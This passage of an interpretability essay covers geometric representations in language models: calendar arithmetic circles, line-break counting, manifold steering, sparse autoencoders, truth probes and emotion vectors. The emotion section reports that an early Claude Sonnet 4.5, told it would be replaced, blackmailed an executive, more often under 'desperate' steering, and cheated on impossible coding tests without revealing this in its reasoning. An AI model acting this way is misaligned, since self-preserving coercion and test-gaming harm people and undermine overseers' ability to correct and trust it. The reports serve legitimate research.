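So Llama doesn't use the visible circle of months to do the addition. The circle probably identifies the starting month, judging by interventions on the closely related Llama 3 8B, and it reappears when the model prepares to output the answer.

The 28 units use circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit base-10 numbers rather than calendars. On the circle with period 10, for example, numbers ten apart share the same point. For four hours after 18:00, the sum is 22, which is at 144° on the circle with period 5, 72° on the one with period 10, and 36° on the one with period 20. Each unit pushes in a fixed direction on its circle, and the pushes add up to roughly the correct angle. When Feucht and colleagues turned off just the two units with period 2, which separate odd from even, probability moved to the neighbouring answers.

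Researchers found these circles with probes trained only on ordinary sums, then used them to change the model's answers about days, months and hours. For "four months after March", setting the circles to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked on average, but the researchers had to use positions ten times as far from the centre as normal, and it failed for some questions. The evidence for what the units do is stronger than the evidence that these circles alone control the answer.

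The base-10 circles may also explain why some answers were too large by exactly 100. Every period on the list divides 100, so 14 and 114 are at the same point on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent hundreds when it answers calendar questions. Someone who knew only that these 28 units affect the answer would have no reason to expect 114 rather than, for example, 117.

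Some of the mechanism is still unclear. The days seem to have unexpected numbers, with Monday behaving like 5 in some experiments, and the researchers can't fully explain why. They also didn't study how the model turns 14 into February. They tested only one model on addition, so other models might use the visible circle in a way that Llama-3.1-8B doesn't.

### How a model senses the end of a line

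A better case for visible geometry comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025. Many documents have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts their next word also has to predict where each line ends. The study explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

The task is harder for a language model than for a person, because the model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) with no information about their length. In one example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten more characters, including a space and a full stop, so the model should start a new line. If the next word were "tin", it would fit. The model has to count the characters so far, work out the limit from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the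 length of the word it is about to write.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages, and within those dimensions the averages formed a twisting curve, a little like a helix. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but its accuracy didn't reveal this shape, because a weighted sum can rise steadily along a straight line or along a curve that also bends in other directions.

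The width limit has a similar curve, and the model compares the two in its attention layers, where each attention head transforms two tokens' vectors and takes their dot product. Before one head's transformation, the vectors for a count and a width point in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterward, each count lines up almost perfectly with a width slightly larger than itself, with a similarity close to 1, so the head responds strongly when the line is nearly full. Another head in the same layer, chosen at random, showed no such pattern.

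A simplified example on a unit circle shows why comparing a character count with a line width needs a curve. Suppose a count of i characters lies at an angle of 2i° and a width of k characters at 2k°, and the attention head rotates every count by another 10°. The dot product of the rotated count and the width is then cos(2i° + 10° − 2k°), which is largest when five characters remain. It is 1 for a count of 45 and a width of 50, and also for a count of 75 and a width of 80, but only 0.64 for a count of 20 and a width of 50.

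With one dimension, the head could do little more than multiply the character count by the line width. The product would be 2,250 both for 45 characters on a 50-character line, which leaves five, and for 30 characters on a 75-character line, which leaves 45. The product only grows as the numbers grow, so it has no peak when the line is almost full.

One head can't measure the remaining space precisely. The first head described by Gurnee and colleagues gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. The model uses several heads that turn the curve by different amounts, and the sum of their outputs separates all the relevant distances. Near the end of the model, the remaining space and the length of the next word vary in directions almost at right angles, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. A boundary based on average vectors predicted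 line breaks in real text with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

To test this account, the researchers removed the six-dimensional space for the count. This made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break but had little effect otherwise. They also replaced the count's position in that space with the average position for another count, which changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".

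They also used their account to create an illusion. In records of code changes, the characters "@@" mark a place where a line count might start, and some of the heads that count characters attend to them. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line's length, those heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model stopped predicting a new line. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive were mainly pairs that appear in code or that separate pieces of text.

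This is the clearest example here of a network exploiting a structural correspondence. The head responds to the relation between a count and a width, not to particular counts, so one transformation works for every line length. The distances that matter are those after the head applies its weights, as one would expect if the network's own processing supplies the metric.

Gurnee and colleagues accept that one can describe the same mechanism without the curve. They had first found ten learned directions, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and traced which later parts each one affected. They consider that description true but needlessly complicated, and call the added complication a "complexity tax". So the curve is a simpler description of the same causes, and it makes clear that many separate interactions are instances of one rotation. It also helped the researchers make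 a prediction. After discovering one of these heads, they correctly predicted that there had to be others, because one head's output couldn't curve enough to separate all the distances.

### Steering along a curve

Researchers often try to control a model by adding a vector to its activations, which moves them in a straight line. If the model represents something on a curve, the line may pass through points outside the normal range of its activations. On the circle of days, for example, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday is only 22% as far from the centre as the days are.

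In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering a model's activations in a straight line with steering them along a curve. Many of them work at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in showing that geometry helps to control models. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer 28 activation vectors for each answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew another curve through the model's usual output probabilities. Then they moved the activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the first curve or in a straight line, and measured how far the outputs strayed from the usual ones.

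For output probabilities p and q, the distance was

d(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is 0 when the two are the same. These are the average distances from the curve of usual outputs:

| Quantity | Steering along the curve | Steering in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve was on average 2.8 times better than steering along a straight line. It moved the model's answer through the days in order, while the straight path made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues also tried the reverse, searching for activations that would move the model's outputs smoothly through the usual outputs. The path they found was closer to the activation curve than the straight line was. For days, the curve accounted for 77% of the variation along that path, compared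 with 42% for the straight line.

The method has a built-in advantage, because the curve passes through the average activations for each answer. Putting the model into its usual state for Tuesday should produce its usual output for Tuesday. The experiment is also weak evidence about how the model calculates. Steering at layer 28 changes the answer the model is about to give, well after Llama does the addition at layer 18 and after the circle of days has reappeared. Wurgaft and colleagues list this among their limitations, since all their experiments manipulate outputs directly rather than intermediate steps.

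*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, October 2026) tested the points between the days of the week by moving activations around the same kind of curve in the same model, but at layer 2. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, so the model behaved as if it had seven separate states. Steering produced a smooth change only at layers close to the output.

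Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the points between days represent anything. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Tuesday" moves the vector slightly towards Monday, and suggested that the circle might represent continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3°, compared with gaps of 44° to 60° between days, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by between one and two hours.

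Uncertainty between two days didn't produce vectors between them on the circle either. With sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vector moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the days. These results are fairly convincing for days, which are a discrete set anyway, but Gupta and colleagues did not test quantities that vary continuously, such as colour.

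For days of the week, the shape explains the order in which answers appear during steering and why a straight path skips some of them. A list of what each of the seven states causes would leave out both. But the smooth curve between the states comes from the researchers' method of joining the points, and nothing suggests that the model uses the curve to represent times between one day and the next.

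Wurgaft and colleagues found a more promising case in a small video model that predicts the next image of a car on a hill. Steering the activations in a straight line between two car positions produced a blurred car that then jumped to its destination. Steering them along the activation curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. They report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation curve and along the output curve, but they calculated the outputs from the activations, so the images are better evidence. In the images, the car appears at positions between the two endpoints, as we should expect if points along the activation curve represent positions on the hill.

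## What each position implies for interpreting a network

The researchers who found curves representing days and line lengths mostly knew which quantity they were looking for. Someone studying a language model without a particular quantity in mind needs a way to find candidates. A popular method is to train a sparse autoencoder, which learns a set of directions. Engels and colleagues used this method in their search for circles. What we can learn about the model from these directions depends on what makes a direction meaningful.

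### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns from another network's activation vectors. It turns each vector **h** into a long list of strengths, **f**, and then tries to rebuild **h** from them:

**f** = ReLU(W**h** + **b**)

**ĥ** = f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + fₙ**d**ₙ

The directions **d**₁ to **d**ₙ, each of length 1, are called features. Training adjusts them, along with W and **b**, to reduce

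|**h** − **ĥ**|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the vector. The second penalises high strengths, which pushes most of them to 0, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the strongest features. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) used 24,576 features for one part of GPT-2 Small, with an average of 32 active at a time.

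To label a feature, a researcher collects the passages that activate it most and looks for what they have in common. If they all mention bridges, the label is "bridges". This assumes that concepts correspond to directions, and that a feature means whatever activates it. The second assumption is a simple causal theory of content, so it has the disjunction problem. If an occasional passage about a viaduct in fog also activates the feature, the method gives no way to tell whether that is a mistake or part of the feature's meaning. The label also leaves out what the model does with the feature.

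Suppose we train an autoencoder with three features on the four-picture network, where the cat is at (2, 0), the dog at (2, 1.2), the car at (0, 2) and the truck at (0, 3). With one feature for each hidden unit, the dog needs two features, and the strengths for all four pictures add up to 10.2. If the third feature points at the dog, the dog needs only that one, at a strength of 2.33, and the total falls to 9.33. The lower total favors features that we would label "cat", "dog" and "machine". These labels correctly describe what activates each feature, but the network's readout treats cats and dogs exactly alike.

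### Features of the activations and features of the model

In 2025, some interpretability researchers argued that this problem affects any method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation. Such methods tend to find features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in the vectors. Understanding the model requires features of the model, which are the parts its own computations work with. One more exact approach is to look for the features that give the simplest diagram of what affects what across the whole model.

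The geometry of a representation and its functional role can differ because activations preserve patterns in the data that the model never uses. Suppose a model's inputs are pairs of numbers that always lie on a curve, but the model treats the two numbers as unrelated. The curve will still appear in the activations and look meaningful. Even when a model uses a curve, an autoencoder may divide it differently than the model does. It might find 500 features, each active on a short stretch, while later layers use 100 directions that are coarse in most places and fine where precision matters.

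An autoencoder can also merge features that are separate in the model. If later layers read colour and shape separately, the model's features are "red", "blue", "square" and "circle". But the autoencoder's sparsity penalty favours a merged "red square" feature, because it describes a red square with one active feature instead of two.

The last example concerns by-products of a computation. Ten ReLU units can approximate x² if the outgoing weights add up their activities in the right proportions. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional space then matters. The vectors also vary in other directions, as a by-product, and the vectors alone don't show which direction matters. Here we could read it off the outgoing weights, but that is no longer practical in a layer of 40,000 units that computes 80,000 such functions, because the functions share units. The by-products would also be active on related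 inputs, so they could look interpretable.

Some readers replied that features can be useful even if they don't match the model's own. If "red square" and "red circle" have the same effects on later layers, a researcher can infer that those layers use redness. Likewise, the "cat" and "dog" features both push the small network's output towards "animal". The critics answered that the same argument would defend individual units, since those describe the activations without error. If researchers have to work out from downstream effects how to regroup the features, they are doing the job the autoencoder was supposed to do.

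Another reply was that interventions can show which features the model uses. Interventions help, but a successful one doesn't show that the feature is exactly right, because a direction close to one the model uses will also have effects. The critics' argument seems to establish that a label based on activating inputs is a hypothesis about the model, and that testing it requires information from outside the layer. The critics accept that their argument doesn't prove the method hopeless.

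One reader objected to the opposite approach of relying on weights alone. Someone could know every weight in a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe, because that depends on what A and B are. The example of identical networks trained on different lakes, based on Putnam's planet, illustrates the same point. This objection supports the part of the functional position about a state's causes, while the critics' argument supports the part about its effects.

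### Decomposing the weights

Transcoders partly account for what a layer does, because they learn features that predict its output from its input. But if a layer only rotates its input, any irrelevant curve in the input will also be in the output, and a transcoder will describe it in both.

A more radical alternative is to break up the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains the reasoning: if training writes mechanisms into the weights, that is a natural place to look for them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix approximately as a sum of simple pieces:

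W ≈ **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

Each piece adds **u** to the output in proportion to how far the incoming vector extends along **v**. The method looks for pieces such that only a few matter for any one input, and the rest can be removed in any combination without changing the model's output. In the four-picture network, the weights leading into the second hidden unit would count as unnecessary for every picture. An autoencoder would use a feature to represent the difference between cats and dogs, but this method would discard that difference.

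For each token, the model needed about 205 of the roughly 10,000 pieces in use. With only the pieces rated as important, its prediction loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training. That increase is substantial, but Bushnaq and colleagues note that an earlier autoencoder with 16 million features did about as badly when it replaced just one layer of GPT-4. The pieces rated as unnecessary were not always safe to remove. A short search for the most damaging combination changed the outputs moderately, and a search eight times as long ruined them.

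Cao and colleagues found that this method worked poorly on larger models. They argue that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone don't show which pieces matter for the activations the model actually produces. Their own method learns features of the activations and pieces of the weights together, so that each feature switches one piece on or off. To test how interpretable the pieces were, they gave a language model four passages that activated a piece and one that activated a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time:

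| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Weights and activations | 68% | 62% | 57% |

This test covers only what activates a piece, so it has the same limits as labelling. The researchers also removed pieces from the weights and measured how selectively this changed a chosen feature. In Qwen-3-8B, their method was 6.7 times as selective as removing random pieces, compared with 0.9 times for the weights-only method. But the features came from a separate sparse autoencoder and may not be features of the model, and the researchers tested only one weight matrix in each model.

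More convincing evidence comes from how GPT-2 Small chooses between two names. Removing one pair of pieces from an attention head greatly reduced the attention that helps the model avoid the repeated name. The combined approach looks promising, but nobody has yet shown that it recovers the features of a large model as a whole.

### Does a direction represent truth?

When researchers want to know what a model believes, it matters that what activates a direction can differ from what the model does with it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes two relevant findings. Marks and Tegmark found a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones, and Li and others made models more truthful by pushing activations along such a direction. If the direction represents truth, researchers could use it to detect when a model says something it takes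 to be false. But it might instead represent something that usually accompanies truth.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. All of them come in degrees.

Accuracy requires that the verdicts we decode are mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. Researchers can test this only with settled, uncontroversial claims, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had been over 80% accurate on common facts and found that their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% on sentences containing "not".

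Coherence requires that the verdicts fit together. A model that accepts "Paris is in France" should reject "Paris is not in France", and rewording a claim shouldn't change the verdict. Researchers can check this without knowing the answers. For example, a model should accept either that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or that it is odd, but not both. But the beliefs of most Westerners could be coherent too, so this test can't distinguish those beliefs from the truth.

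Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work for cities, numbers and every other subject. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it partly on practical grounds. If a model tracked truth in a different way for each subject, it would in a sense have beliefs, but we couldn't read them on subjects where we don't already know the answers.

Use requires that the state guide the output as a belief would. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If we push its state for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false", it should recommend something worse. This is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because a belief's effect on behaviour depends on other things, such as whether the speaker means to be honest or to lie.

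The three positions would give these standards different weights. Uniformity, at least in its simplest form, is a claim about geometry because it requires a single direction. Use is a claim about functional role. Accuracy and coherence together resemble a structural correspondence in which the relation between a claim and its denial is one of the relations that must match. On the combined position, that match counts only if the model exploits it.

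### How truth probes fare on unfamiliar data

Recent studies evaluate probes by the probability that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" in four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were nearly perfect on new sentences of this kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0, as would a probe that detected whether a city and a country belong together. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence, so a study of a single layer could have concluded either that the probes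 detect truth or that they detect only this match, depending on the layer.

Probes from later layers had limits as well. At layer 25 of 32, a probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on claims about five cities, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also made the truth direction nearly perpendicular to the one found without the question. On the geometric position, this looks like a change in the model's concept of truth. A functional theorist would first ask whether later layers use the two directions in the same way. Poulis and colleagues didn't test this because they left the models' outputs to future work.

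*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. They did about as badly when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, which made true statements count as lies.

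A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a general direction exists even though training on one kind of truth doesn't find it. But that direction can't simply mean "true", because in one dataset the true statements count as lies. Something like "honest in this context" fits better. Accuracy on varied data has made the label more reliable, but it has also changed what the label should be.

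Ying and colleagues then tested use in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 factual questions. They extracted directions specific to one kind of data and a general direction from a mixture that included factual statements and sycophantic answers. Pushing the activations along the specific directions raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average. Pushing along the general direction lowered them by about 7%, and the direction specific to sycophantic answers lowered them even more. These effects are small, and the test covered only factual questions, which favors most of the specific directions. Still, the general direction, which came closest to satisfying uniformity, did worse on use than most of the specific ones.

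A narrower belief can control a model's output in some layers. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes a model trained to base its recommendations on beliefs that it updates with new evidence. Replacing the model's state in layers 18 to 25 with a typical state for a different belief changed the recommendation in the expected way, with a balanced accuracy of 0.77. In higher layers the belief could still be decoded, but replacing it no longer controlled the answer, much as in Cacioli's experiment with numbers.

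*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that the most capable models are much less likely to give incompatible answers when a question is reframed. This consistency makes it more reasonable to say that a model has beliefs, but it doesn't show which internal states carry them. The paper also found that a model's beliefs change as it reasons, so it can matter whether we attribute a belief to the model or to one running copy of it.

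These results support the claim that language models carry information about truth in several forms and use some of it on particular subjects, but they don't yet show that a single direction indicates what a model believes across subjects. The probing studies used models well behind today's best, which may represent truth more uniformly.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) combines evidence about geometry and behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, the model wrote short stories about characters who felt it. The researchers averaged the activation vectors from each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed directions that varied a lot in neutral text.

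The resulting emotion vectors have an orderly geometry, with fear near anxiety and joy near excitement. The direction in which the vectors vary most correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and the second-largest direction of variation correlates at 0.66 with ratings of its intensity. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, and suspect that a simple model of word meanings would show something similar. So the geometry supports the claim that the model's emotion concepts are organised like ours, but it is weak evidence that they affect what the model does.

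Texts that never name an emotion provide evidence about what activates an emotion vector. When a user reported taking a painkiller, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous raised the activation of the "terrified" vector in later layers. The vector therefore responds to the meaning of the situation, not just to emotional words.

To test whether emotion vectors affect behavior, the researchers added them to the model's activations or subtracted them. In one test, the model plays an assistant that learns from company emails that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the length of a typical activation vector, raised this to 72%. Subtracting that vector or adding the "calm" vector lowered the rate to 0%. On programming tasks with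 tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted "desperate" and about 70% when they added it. Some of its reasoning showed no sign of desperation even as it cheated, so reading the text wouldn't have revealed the cause.

These interventions are strong evidence that the vectors can change behaviour, but weaker evidence of how much emotion concepts contribute in ordinary use, because adding a vector can produce states that rarely occur naturally. Two other results help show that contribution: subtracting "desperate" reduced blackmail below its normal rate, and the prompts that led to more blackmail without any intervention also activated "desperate" more. As the researchers stress, neither result implies that the model feels anything.

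The effects don't follow the geometry closely. "Happy" and "sad" are at opposite ends of the pleasantness scale, but adding either vector reduced blackmail. A little anger increased it, while a lot led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, giving up its leverage. Someone who knew only the geometry would probably have predicted neither result.

The study also found two sets of vectors with much the same internal arrangement but nearly at right angles to each other. One set represents the emotions of whoever is speaking, and the other represents those of the other person in the conversation. The sets differ in whose emotion activates them. If content depended only on the distances within each set, the two would represent the same thing.

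Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a probe to detect emotions that a character has but may not be expressing. On held-out dialogues, it picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The held-out dialogues came from the same sources as the training data, so testing on them couldn't reveal that the probe had learned quirks of those dialogues. The researchers therefore declined to conclude that the model keeps a constant record of each character's emotions.

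### What each kind of evidence supports

A researcher who accepts the geometric position can treat a well-mapped activation space as an account of what the model represents, and use interventions to confirm it. On the functional position, the map suggests where to intervene, and the content depends on what the interventions and the causes show. On the combined position, the researcher also has to change the relations among the vectors and see whether the model does worse. The same result can therefore support quite different claims:

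| Evidence | Geometric position | Functional position | Combined position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation vectors form clusters | The layer has a concept for each cluster | The inputs in a cluster affect the layer similarly, which leaves its content open | The clusters may be vehicles, if later processing treats their members alike |
| A probe is accurate | The property has a place in the layer's space of concepts | The layer carries information about the property, which the network may not use | The network could exploit the information |
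| Two networks get a high similarity score | They share many concepts | They arrange the tested inputs similarly, but may use them differently | They may share a structure, if each network exploits it |
| An intervention changes the output as predicted | The vector's position has the effects we would expect from its content | The state plays at least part of the role that gives it that content | The network uses the state, and also its relations to other states if changing those relations matters |
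| The network behaves as predicted on new inputs | The new inputs fall in the right regions | The state keeps its role beyond the training data, which helps to rule out rival contents | The match with the world helps to explain the success, if disrupting the match causes failures |
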